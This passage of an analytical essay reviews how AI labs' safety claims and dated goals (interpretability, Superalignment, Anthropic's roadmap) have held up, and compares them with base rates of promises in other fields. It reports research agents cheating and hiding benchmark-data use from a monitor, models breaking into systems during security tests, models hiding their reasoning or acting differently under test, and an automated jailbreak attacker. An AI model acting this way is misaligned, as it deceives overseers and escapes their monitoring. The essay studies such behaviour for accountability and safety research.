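Almost all of these results come from the companies that sell the models and decide what to publish. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold Haiku's results, but readers cannot verify its claim that they were uninformative. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) argues that companies often publish numbers without explaining why these imply safety. For example, OpenAI's o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on three of four biology tests, but OpenAI concluded that the model fell short of the company's threshold for dangerous ability. It did not say what result would have changed that conclusion.

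The way a company scores a test can also greatly change the result. Stein-Perlman points out that Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then recalculated it as about 0.72 after giving the model several attempts. These criticisms concern tests of what a model can do, which the companies based their safety claims on in 2025. They have since become relevant to tests of behaviour too, because Anthropic relies partly on its alignment assessment in its August 2026 report to argue that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely.

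METR reviewed that part of the argument in October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*) says they questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. The review is a useful check on Anthropic's reasoning, but reviewers who see only a company's report can't repeat its experiments or tell what the company left out.

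METR had much better access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study it published in November on how much AI is speeding up research at the company. The study discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, so the public got an independent opinion without most of the evidence behind it. In a companion review of the report's section on automated research (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

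Even full access would not show whether a method reduced harm, because that requires knowing how much harm the same product would have done without it. Comparing one model with the next doesn't settle this, since companies change many things between models, and attackers and users change too. Tests with safeguards on and off come closest because the model stays the same, but they count successful attacks in a test rather than injuries or losses. OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update had real users and two versions of the product. A similar trial could measure harm, if a company recorded it and was willing to publish the results.

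Academic research provides little evidence about deployed systems. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) examined 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 and classed 2,182 of them as safety research. Only 0.8% of the safety papers, about 17, drew on evidence from deployed systems, compared with 4.8% of papers on AI ethics. Just 0.4% of the safety papers involved audits, while 94% relied on automated measurements.

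Silva and Oduro made the count to support an argument that safety research neglects harm to Black people, and they used a narrow definition of safety centred on highly capable systems. A language model coded the papers from their titles and abstracts alone, so it would have missed any that mentioned a deployed system only in the main text. The count covered only conference papers, so it left out system cards and company posts, where most of the evidence on deployed systems appears. But the true share would have to be several times higher to change the overall conclusion. Researchers outside the labs seldom have access to usage records, so they study the models and benchmarks they can get.

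## Dated goals, and what labs and critics said later

None of the twelve research announcements in the sample gave a date, but labs have set dates elsewhere, and several of these have passed or soon will. Researchers and critics have also explained what they got wrong in their earlier statements about interpretability.

### Amodei's goal for 2027

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei gave the best-known deadline for interpretability, Anthropic's goal of getting to "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also made a forecast that is easy to confuse with this goal. He would "bet strongly" that, on its current trajectory, interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or by April 2035 at the latest.

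A company can set itself a goal that it expects to miss, so the 2027 date is weak evidence of how likely Amodei thought success was. The bet does express a probability, though without a number, but it concerns a more powerful tool, so missing the 2027 goal would not refute it. Amodei compared this tool to an MRI scanner. Developers would scan a model for deception, power-seeking, vulnerability to jailbreaks and many other problems, use further training to fix what they found, and scan again.

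Amodei had a reason to aim for an earlier date than the bet required. He warns in the essay that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. A scanner that first worked in 2033 would meet the terms of the bet but come years too late for the first of those systems.

The goal is hard to score because its key terms are undefined. "By 2027" could mean before the year starts, which is less than four weeks away as of early December 2026, or before it ends. "Most" requires a total, but nobody knows how many problems a model has because some are undiscovered. It is also unclear whether a harmless quirk counts as much as a hidden aim.

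"Reliably" has to cover false alarms as well as missed problems. Suppose a tool catches 90% of seriously flawed models and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. If 50 models in 1,000 are seriously flawed, the tool will catch 45 of them and flag 95 sound models. Only about a third of the flagged models will be seriously flawed, and a developer might soon start to ignore the tool's alarms.

A fair version of the question might be whether, by 31 December 2027, auditors with interpretability tools will find more than half of the unplanted flaws in a blind test, raise few false alarms, and do better than auditors without the tools. No result so far comes close. In the 2026 test with a planted hidden objective, agents with the best interpretability tool but no access to training data succeeded in at most 15% of their attempts.

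Anthropic's experience with its own models also suggests that interpretability does not yet reliably detect most problems. After Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe. Its researchers also failed to find a single root cause for the biased reasoning of Claude Mythos 5 in one of the incidents. The audits combined several methods, so the failure was not due to interpretability alone, but a tool that reliably detected most problems should have given some warning. The goal will almost certainly not be met on the earlier reading of "by 2027". It could still be met on the later reading, though a great deal remains to be done in a year.

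### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), OpenAI announced a team that would aim to solve, within four years, the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led the team.

They planned to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. The first such system would have to be trustworthy. The team hoped to train it through scalable oversight, search automatically for bad behaviour and suspicious internal workings, and test the procedure on models they had deliberately misaligned. The plan therefore depended on progress in scalable oversight, robustness and interpretability.

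A footnote to OpenAI's announcement defines success as persuading researchers in machine learning and AI safety that the problem was solved. This criterion is better than most because people outside the company would judge the result, although the footnote does not specify how many of them would have to agree. OpenAI called the goal incredibly ambitious and said that it was optimistic but that success was not guaranteed.

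The company also pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, to be used over the four years. This pledge concerned the company's own conduct, so it is not a safety promise in the sense used here, but it affects whether the research had a fair chance. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work who said that the team never received anything close to that share. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for extra chips. In May 2024, ten months after the announcement, Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people and reassigned those who remained.

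It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke the pledge as written. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% a year at first and most of the total in the final year. OpenAI had also promised the computing power to the problem of superintelligence alignment and expected other teams to contribute, so their work might also count.

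Kahn's sources spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. However, Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and five of the sources agreed. They disagreed about when the shortage began. Most said it grew worse after the board's failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but one said the team had been short of computing power from the start. The evidence that the team lacked the resources it expected is strong, even if the pledge is worded so that OpenAI could argue it was kept.

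Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and described a different approach, which Kahn summarises as putting much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical work for more powerful future ones. The original deadline is July 2027, so the goal has not formally expired. Strict credit would count only the effort OpenAI announced, which ended in 2024 without reaching the goal, while lenient credit would also count automated researchers that other companies built on the same idea.

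### Automated researchers in 2026

Leike returned to the idea at Anthropic. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents built to work on weak-to-strong generalization, the problem Leike's former team had introduced. Nine copies of Claude proposed training methods, ran experiments and learned from the results. Anthropic reports that after 800 combined hours, at a cost of about $18,000, the agents had recovered 97% of the performance gap on a set of chat data, far outperforming the human researchers' baseline.

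*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to improve a small open model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method and wrote it up before seeing any results. A separate AI monitor checked the code. The agent then trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again, with access to the other agents' findings.

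For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The agents had to close the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result of 1 on three to five benchmarks. Their overall score was the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each. If a method closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, its overall score was zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by fixing only the easiest test. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

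| Failure | Share of the gap that the best method closed |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored) | 96% |
| Deception | 82% |
| Prompt injection | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Privacy violation | 57% |
| Power-seeking | 41% |
| Hallucination (claims that the source does not support) | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
| Sycophancy | 26% |

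For all ten failures, the improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen. They also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly held in longer conversations with an AI auditor. This is strong evidence that the agents did more than learn the tests. The smallest improvement was in sycophancy, the fault that OpenAI's checks missed in 2025.

The comparison with people is less convincing. Chen and colleagues asked 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours developing an idea. On all seven failures the researchers worked on, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after about six hours on average. Anthropic's announcement gives 85% for the agents on deception, slightly above the paper's figure, and 20% for the people. But the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly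 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. For this reason, Chen and colleagues say they do not treat it as a direct comparison. They see it as support for having people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

The researchers also found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs, and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and others used benchmark data and hid this from the monitor. The 2.4% rate is low, but it includes only the cheating that the researchers detected, and OpenAI's plan would have relied on such systems to do far more research than people could check.

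These agents meet part of the description of an automated alignment researcher, because they can improve a model's behaviour when a benchmark measures their success. Chen and colleagues chose the ten failures because such benchmarks exist for them, and they name scalable oversight as an example of research that is much harder to supervise. Solving superintelligence alignment would require a lot of that harder research, including deciding which problems to work on.

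Models have so far shown little skill at those decisions. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and tested whether they could tell which proposal in each pair experienced researchers would prefer. To make the labels more consistent, the team let researchers discuss their disagreements and kept only the judgements those researchers held with strong confidence. *TASTE* estimates that experienced researchers would agree with the final labels 77% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time.

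With 92 pairs, random guessing would do as well as Fable 5 about one time in 25, so its modest score could be partly luck. The benchmark measures agreement with people, but a model that disagreed with them could sometimes be right. Checking this would require carrying out both proposals in each pair and comparing the results.

With about seven months left before OpenAI's original deadline, there is good evidence that AI can speed up alignment research on problems people already know how to measure. None of this evidence would meet the standard in the footnote, which was to persuade the safety community that superintelligence alignment is solved.

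### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

In February 2026, Anthropic published a more modest set of dated goals, its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which covers security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy. Anthropic hoped that public deadlines would push its departments to work together, and said it would try not to weaken goals simply because it could not carry them out. Anthropic's *Previous goals* preserves the original wording of each goal the company has finished or changed, in several cases with a statement of how confident the company was.

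| Goal | Target date | Stated confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | High | Finished on 29 March |
| Choose and begin one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | High | Two under way by 2 April |
| Plan a research environment with extreme security | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | None given | Postponed, then "broadly achieved" |
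| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | None given | Declared complete by 8 July |
| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | None given | Achieved |
| Uphold Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | High for some parts, moderate for others | Retired on 19 October, partly unmet |
| Find jailbreaks at least as well as outside participants do | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | Finished on 6 October 2026 |

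Some of these goals required little more than deciding to do the work. A company that is highly confident it can write a report in six weeks should usually be right. The jailbreak goal was much less certain, and Anthropic warned at the start that it was a research problem and that progress would be hard to predict.

For that goal, Anthropic wanted an internal method that could match the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding ways past its filters. It built an automated attacker and tested it on the eight questions about biological weapons and three generations of filters that the participants had faced. The automated attacker beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and filter, and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

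This is one of the clearest cases of a lab setting a measurable goal for safety research and meeting it early. The human comparison was fixed in advance, and the questions and filters were the same for both sides. The result shows that Anthropic can find weaknesses faster. Whether its products are safer depends on how well it fixes those weaknesses, which the goal did not cover.

Anthropic postponed the plan for an extremely secure research environment because it wanted staff to work on more ordinary security improvements first. In May it also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes and intended to run some of its systems in isolated environments soon, so the extra months seem to have been useful. However, it had largely set aside the physical security controls in the original description, and "broadly achieved" is a generous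 verdict on what was left.

The alignment goal matters most for judging the research in this report. Claude's constitution sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. The company said it would keep the public version up to date, check its training data against the constitution, and assess its models with interpretability and other methods. It also promised to thoroughly test its arguments that its models were aligned, probably by trying its methods on models it had deliberately misaligned.

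When it retired the goal, Anthropic reported that it had kept the constitution current and assessed its models systematically. It had also tested its alignment arguments, but less extensively than it had intended. It had earlier expressed high confidence in this part of the goal, although it had also warned that its earlier tests were too limited. It had checked a sample of training data, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped checking routinely. That may be sensible if the check adds nothing, but it leaves the promised process unfinished.

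The verdict on interpretability is harder to accept. The goal was to use interpretability in a way that "produces meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone", meaning that it reveals something that testing a model's behaviour would not. Anthropic says interpretability has become an important part of its assessments and features in all recent system cards. That addresses whether Anthropic used the method on deployed systems, but not whether it beat simpler methods. The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is good evidence that interpretability can add something, but it took place before Anthropic set the goal.

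Anthropic wrote these goals, chose when to change them and graded the results. Outsiders can see only a redacted version of the roadmap. Under the old wording, Anthropic had 90 days to publish a revised constitution after revising it internally. In July it changed the starting point to the deployment of a model trained on the revised constitution, and described the change as a clarification. A company grading itself will be tempted to read its goals generously. The archive reduces this problem because anyone can compare the old wording with Anthropic's verdict and come to a different conclusion.

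As of 19 October 2026, Anthropic had open goals for security, monitoring, investigating attacks and policy, with dates from December 2026 to July 2027. It had no dated goal for alignment. It said it wanted to think about which goals would be most effective, and committed only to keeping its constitution up to date. Yet in its roadmap, Anthropic still expects to be carrying out systematic alignment audits consistently by early 2027, because AI might be able to automate the work of large research teams by then.

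### Two interpretability teams change direction

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks and would work on practical safety problems instead. It changed its goals partly because its experiments with sparse autoencoders had been disappointing, and partly because newer models had begun to show behaviour worth investigating, such as acting differently when they detected signs of a test.

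The team also described obstacles to full understanding that it did not expect to overcome soon. The reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders showed no sign of going away. When researchers switch off one component of a network to learn what it does, other components may take over its function, making the result misleading. Models had also begun to work in many steps and use outside tools, so there was much more to explain.

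For much of 2024, the team had tried to make autoencoders rebuild activations more accurately with fewer active features. It admitted that it had no way of knowing how accurate they needed to be, or what a better score would let anyone do. In hindsight, it thought it had learned little in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* about whether autoencoders could do what it hoped.

The team now starts with a practical goal, picks a task that can show progress toward it using today's models, and tries the simplest methods first. It calls such tasks "proxy tasks" because success on them only stands in for success on future systems. The danger is that a method does well on the task for the wrong reason. For example, a lie detector that reacted only when a model openly planned to lie would get a perfect score on some tests but miss more careful deception.

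*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that an additional researcher would probably do more good on practical problems than on the more ambitious research. It did not call the ambitious research useless or say it should stop, and the team could not rule out that it would succeed with more time and money. The team argued that ambitious work should also have to demonstrate its value on tasks.

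Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team had historically focused on fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the previous year, it had moved towards research that could affect safety work immediately or within six to 18 months. It now focuses on catching misaligned thinking that a model does not put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

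Lindsey presents the change largely as a response to new needs. Developers often monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, but newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Incidents such as the break-ins during cybersecurity tests have also created demand for investigators who can work out what a model was thinking when it acted.

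The shift to practical research may give Anthropic a better chance of meeting Amodei's 2027 goal, because a tool can detect problems without explaining the whole model. His longer bet depended on interpretability staying on the path it was on in April 2025, when the advances that had most encouraged him were features and circuits. If the scanner has not arrived by 2035, he could fairly reply that the research took another path. Anyone scoring the bet should decide now whether it would still stand in that case.

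Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that the ambitious vision for interpretability "just hasn't worked out very well". Nanda used to think interpretability had a low chance of being an incredibly big deal, and now thought it had a high chance of being a "medium big deal". Nanda had become more confident in some methods, including linear probes, which Nanda called simple and boring.

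Nanda no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a model is not deceptive, because too much of the model will remain unexplained and the deception could be in that part. Nanda does not expect any other method to guarantee it either, and compared the task to guaranteeing that a particular person will never betray you. The alternative is to combine imperfect methods. If two checks each catch 70% of dangerous models and their misses are independent, together they catch 91%. They will catch fewer if both tend to miss the same models, so a second check is most valuable when it works differently from the first. Reading a model's activations may therefore be worthwhile even where it is no more accurate than questioning the model.

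Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes the view that full understanding is out of reach. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from an old image-recognition network whose last layer looked hopelessly tangled. After ordinary improvements to the network's design, with no change in its size or training data, 99–100% of the units in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata says people can now understand most units in models with up to trillions of parameters.

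If Cammarata is right, sparse autoencoders were an unnecessary detour, and the labs gave up on the larger ambition just as it was becoming more realistic. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and Goodfire would benefit if it were true. Even if researchers understood most of the units individually, they would still have to learn how the units work together and whether understanding them helps anyone find a dangerous model.

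### A critic's second look

Few critics go back to check their own forecasts, but Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who posts as Charbel-Raphaël, did. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Charbel-Raphaël, 2023) argued that most explanations of how interpretability would reduce risk were weak. About a year and a half later, Segerie went through the post claim by claim and rated how likely each was to have been correct, from under 10% to over 90%.

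| Claim from 2023 | Later verdict |
|---|---|
| Interpretability does not predict future systems well | Correct |
| Other methods are probably better for any practical purpose | Unsure, though "basically right" so far |
| Auditing for deception with interpretability is out of reach | Unsure; now a little too strong |
| Listing all of a model's features is not feasible | Unsure; "I was too confident" |
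| Useful interpretability would make AI dangerously more capable | Probably wrong |
| Useful results would be too dangerous to publish | Wrong |

Sparse autoencoders had worked much better than Charbel-Raphaël expected. In the review, Charbel-Raphaël also concedes that the original post underrated the general value of understanding how models work and was too dismissive of controlling a model through its activations. But Charbel-Raphaël keeps the main objection, and could not name one mechanistic interpretability technique that beat ordinary methods on a realistic task.

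It also gives a reason why even a list of features that looks complete might not show that a model is safe. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it sees a secret trigger, and researchers train their autoencoder on texts without the trigger. They may find no feature for the bad behaviour, because that feature was never active in those texts. Adversarial training has the same difficulty with hidden triggers.

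Richard Ngo, another researcher, objected in 2023 that new science should not have to name its uses in advance, and that interpretability was the best route to understanding neural networks. He agreed, though, that too many junior researchers were probably choosing the field. Charbel-Raphaël partly accepted the point about understanding but still wanted researchers to explain how their work would help.

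The main objection was well supported at the time of the review, and the first large tests of 2025 also supported it, but it is now too sweeping. The Sonnet 4.5 audit used activations to investigate what ordinary tests could not easily reveal, and natural language autoencoders helped agents find a hidden objective when other tools had almost always failed. These are a few successes among many comparisons in which simpler methods did better, so the objection was closer to the truth than the most hopeful announcements.

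### Failure or learning

One could read the changes of direction as an admission of failure. Labs had suggested that breaking models into understandable parts would lead to better monitoring and, eventually, strong assurances about powerful systems. Two leading teams have since prioritized other work, and teams rarely leave a method that is about to succeed. The Google DeepMind team concluded that autoencoders had not been useful enough to justify how much research the field had devoted to them. The new aims are also easier to meet, so a lab could later cite a successful probe or investigation and forget that it had once hoped for much more.

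Others will see the changes as evidence that the field can learn. The Google DeepMind team predicted that autoencoder features would make better detectors, tested this, and published the result when the prediction failed. Redwood Research also corrected its own announcement about adversarial training. Dropping a weak method after two years is far better than defending it for ten, and nobody could have been sure it was weak without trying it.

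The second reading is fair to the researchers, but responding well does not make their forecasts correct. Interpretability has not produced a near-complete understanding of models, and the people who know most about it have lowered their expectations. It has partly fulfilled the narrower hope of helping to monitor models and investigate their behaviour, mainly through probes and steering vectors rather than autoencoders.

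Lindsey gives a range of six to 18 months for research with medium-term effects, and the 18 months end in June 2028. By then, system cards should be able to report specific cases in which monitoring a model's activations caught misbehaviour that its written reasoning and actions did not reveal. Anthropic has not set that as a goal, but it would be a much better test of whether the teams have learned enough than another count of the features its researchers have found.

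## How often such promises come true in other fields

It is too early to know whether the practical interpretability research that Anthropic now favours will succeed. Forecasters usually start from a base rate and adjust it. AI safety has a short record, but researchers in medicine, technology and politics have checked for decades whether old promises came true. They found success rates from about 1% to almost 90%, so the estimate depends heavily on the choice of field.

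### Medicine

*Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, by Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis (2003), is the follow-up study most like scoring safety promises. They searched six major basic science journals from 1979 to 1983 for papers that clearly promised a new way to treat or prevent disease, and found 101. They then checked what had become of each technology by October 2002.

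By then, researchers had tested 27 of the technologies in at least one published randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the treatment. Nineteen had a favourable result in at least one trial. Five had a licence for clinical use, and doctors used only one of the five extensively for its licensed purpose. The success rate is therefore 19% for at least one favourable trial, 5% for a licence and 1% for wide use.

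Three later studies addressed similar questions. Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (*Analysis of animal-to-human translation*, 2024) traced therapies tested in animals. Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues (*From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, 2026) did the same for treatments of acute injuries such as burns and spinal damage. Bailey and Balls (*Clinical impact of high-profile animal-based research reported in the UK national press*, 2020) looked up medical "breakthroughs" British newspapers reported in 1995.

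| Study | Sample | Follow-up | Reached a human trial | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues | 101 papers that promised clinical use | About 20 years | 27% (randomised) | 5% licensed, 1% widely used |
| Ineichen and colleagues | 281 therapies tested in animals | More than 10 years | 40% (randomised) | 5% approved |
| Entwistle and colleagues | 1,257 animal studies, 83 drugs | At least 15 years | 20% of studies (any trial) | 3.6% of drugs approved as the first of their kind for the tested use |
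| Bailey and Balls | 27 newspaper breakthroughs | Over 20 years | Not counted | One clear success (4%) |

The agreement around 5% is partly a coincidence, because the samples differ. Entwistle and colleagues took their 83 drugs from research that had already led to human trials, so the chance for a typical animal study was lower than 3.6%. Bailey works for Cruelty Free International, which campaigns against animal experiments, and some of the verdicts in Bailey's study with Balls are harsh. They graded a gene therapy for cancer as a failure although China had approved a version of it, which seems to fit their definition of a partial success. They also graded pig organs for human patients as a failure. One newspaper had expected the first transplants within a year, but surgeons did not put a genetically modified pig's heart into a living patient until January 2022, 26 years late and after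 the study was finished.

The success rate for the acute injury drugs depends heavily on which approvals count. Besides the three clear successes, regulators had approved four drugs for the tested use with some qualification, such as a similar drug having come first, and another 29 for a different use. Counting all 36 would raise the success rate from 3.6% to 43%. Most of that increase would be undeserved, because a drug's approval for transplant patients does not show that an experiment on brain injuries in rats led to a treatment. The limit on lenient credit guards against the same mistake in safety research.

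Approval also did not settle whether a drug did more good than harm. Entwistle and colleagues found major safety concerns after approval for six of the seven drugs that had succeeded, with or without qualification. The sample is very small, and they added this check partway through the project, but the finding illustrates that a method can pass its tests and enter use before anyone knows its full effects.

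Many medical promises failed because nobody followed them up, so a low approval rate does not mean that most of the original findings were false. *Prof Benchie and Dr Athena* summarises a follow-up by Dan Hackam of 76 prominent animal studies. Randomised trials in people confirmed 37% of them and contradicted 18%, and nobody had tested the other 45%. According to Bailey and Balls, eight of the 76 led to approved therapies. The choice of what to follow up was not always sensible either. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* describes a comparison of 1,026 stroke treatments in which those that went on to human trials had worked no better in animals than the rest.

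### University press releases

Much of the public hears about medical research through press releases. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) examined 462 releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011. The study compared each release with the paper it announced and with any resulting news stories, 668 in all.

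The researchers rated how strongly the claims in each text were worded. On their scale for causal claims, "linked to cancer risk" ranks below "might increase cancer risk", which ranks below "increases cancer risk". They counted a release as exaggerated if its wording was stronger than the paper's. Two people coded the same text for about a quarter of the releases and papers, and they agreed closely (average kappa 0.88).

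Among press releases where each kind of claim was relevant, 40% gave more direct advice than the paper, 33% made a stronger claim about causes, and 36% went further in applying studies of animals or cells to people. When a release overstated what an animal or cell study meant for people, 86% of the news stories did too, compared with 10% when the release did not. The exaggeration usually began in text produced by universities and their scientists. The comparison can't prove that the releases caused the exaggerated stories, since an exciting result may tempt both press officers and reporters to exaggerate.

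Sumner and colleagues did not check whether any treatment worked, so these figures are not success rates. They matter for scoring because a lab's blog post serves much the same purpose as a press release. A scorer who takes promises only from posts will probably record bolder promises than the papers contain, and so find more failures. Anthropic's post on the features of Claude 3 Sonnet was bolder than the paper, although more in emphasis than in fact.

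Sumner and colleagues found little support for a worry labs may have, that caveats would bring them less attention. Among releases that gave advice, 59% of the exaggerated ones led to at least one news story, compared with 52% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Technology forecasts

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts grade the list on a five-point scale, from "Bingo", for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to "What?", short for "What were they thinking?". A forecast counted as accurate if its average grade was at least "Okay", the second-best category.

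Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that about 45% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts came true. They correctly predicted the widespread use of computers in business but were wrong about human hibernation. They had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on the list, which Muehlhauser interprets as huge overconfidence. If they had given every forecast a 90% chance, their Brier score would have been 0.45, much worse than if they had given every forecast a 50% chance.

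About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with half or fewer in every other field. Albright attributes this success to steady trends in cost and capability that were already visible in 1967. AI safety is also a branch of computing, but it has few such trends, so the higher figure may not apply to it. The record for robust image classifiers is one such trend, and it rose quickly for two years and then slowed. There is no series of measurements to extrapolate for the harm that interpretability prevents.

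*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found the same advantage for measured trends. It tested nine possible influences on accuracy, and only the forecasting method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts did better than long-range ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. If this holds for safety research, a lab's researchers may be right about which methods will eventually work but unreliable about whether they will work in time.

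Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, used sales to test predictions by the magazine *Technology Review*. Between 2001 and 2005, the magazine named 40 technologies that it said would soon have a profound impact on the economy and daily life. About a decade later, four of them had annual sales above $10 billion, and 14 had less than $100 million. Funk could not grade seven because their names were too broad. The magazine also missed smartphones, tablets and cloud computing.

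Sales are a poor measure for some of these technologies, such as a new kind of microscope that only laboratories would buy. The date of the check mattered too. Funk estimated the market for natural language processing, one of the magazine's choices for 2001, at $1 billion to $5 billion. The technology looked like a modest success at best in 2015, but it no longer does after ChatGPT.

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) concluded that collections of old forecasts reveal little about whether people can forecast ten or more years ahead. Many of the forecasts are too vague to grade. A 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, for example, did not specify how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Precise forecasts can also be hard to grade, because the records needed to check them may be missing or contradictory. For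 a 1980 prediction that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, graders had to guess at the answer because neither of their two sources gave a figure for that year.

Analysts on the project behind the paper by Fye and colleagues extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents but verified only 1,055, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

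Even when a forecast can be graded, the grade may not show how skilled the forecaster was. Few of the old forecasters stated how confident they were, and usually nobody recorded what an informed outsider would have predicted at the time. A 45% success rate could be excellent if the forecasts were long shots but terrible if they were near-certainties. Muehlhauser also found that forecasters seldom had a clear incentive to be accurate, since most had no plan to check the results. The safety promises in the sample have nearly all of these problems.

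### Election pledges

Politicians keep more of their promises than their reputation suggests. Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2017), in *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges*, followed over 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. Parties that went on to govern at least partly fulfilled a clear majority of theirs.

More detail comes from an earlier version by Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2016), which covered 18,743 pledges. To count as a pledge, a statement had to commit the party to a specific action or outcome that researchers could later check. "We support" was strong enough wording if the policy was testable. "We will ensure that our government shows respect for families" did not count, however firm it sounds. The researchers then used laws, budgets and other records to grade most pledges as fully, partially or not fulfilled. (For Italy and Spain, they recorded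 only whether a party had fulfilled a pledge at least partially.)

In a test of the method, seven researchers independently graded 40 pledges from the same evidence, and any two of them agreed 93% of the time on average. Agreement on what counted as a pledge was lower, averaging 74% when nine researchers read part of a Canadian manifesto. Lists of safety promises probably have the same problem, since the promises are usually worded more vaguely.

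Governing parties at least partly fulfilled 59% of their pledges, or 5,044 of 8,547. In Britain, where one party usually governs alone, the figure was 86%. Parties kept 89% of their pledges to leave things as they were. Without those pledges, the overall rate falls only to 56%, so easy promises do not explain much of the result.

The gap between politics and medicine probably exists mainly because politicians mostly promise actions, while scientists promise discoveries. A government with a majority can cut a tax by passing a law, but a scientist can't make a molecule safe and effective by deciding to. The pledge data support this explanation, since parties that governed alone kept more promises than those in coalitions. Within coalitions, the odds that a party fulfilled a pledge were 85% higher if it held the post of prime minister. However, controlling the relevant ministry made no significant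 difference, so formal power over a subject doesn't fully explain which pledges are kept.

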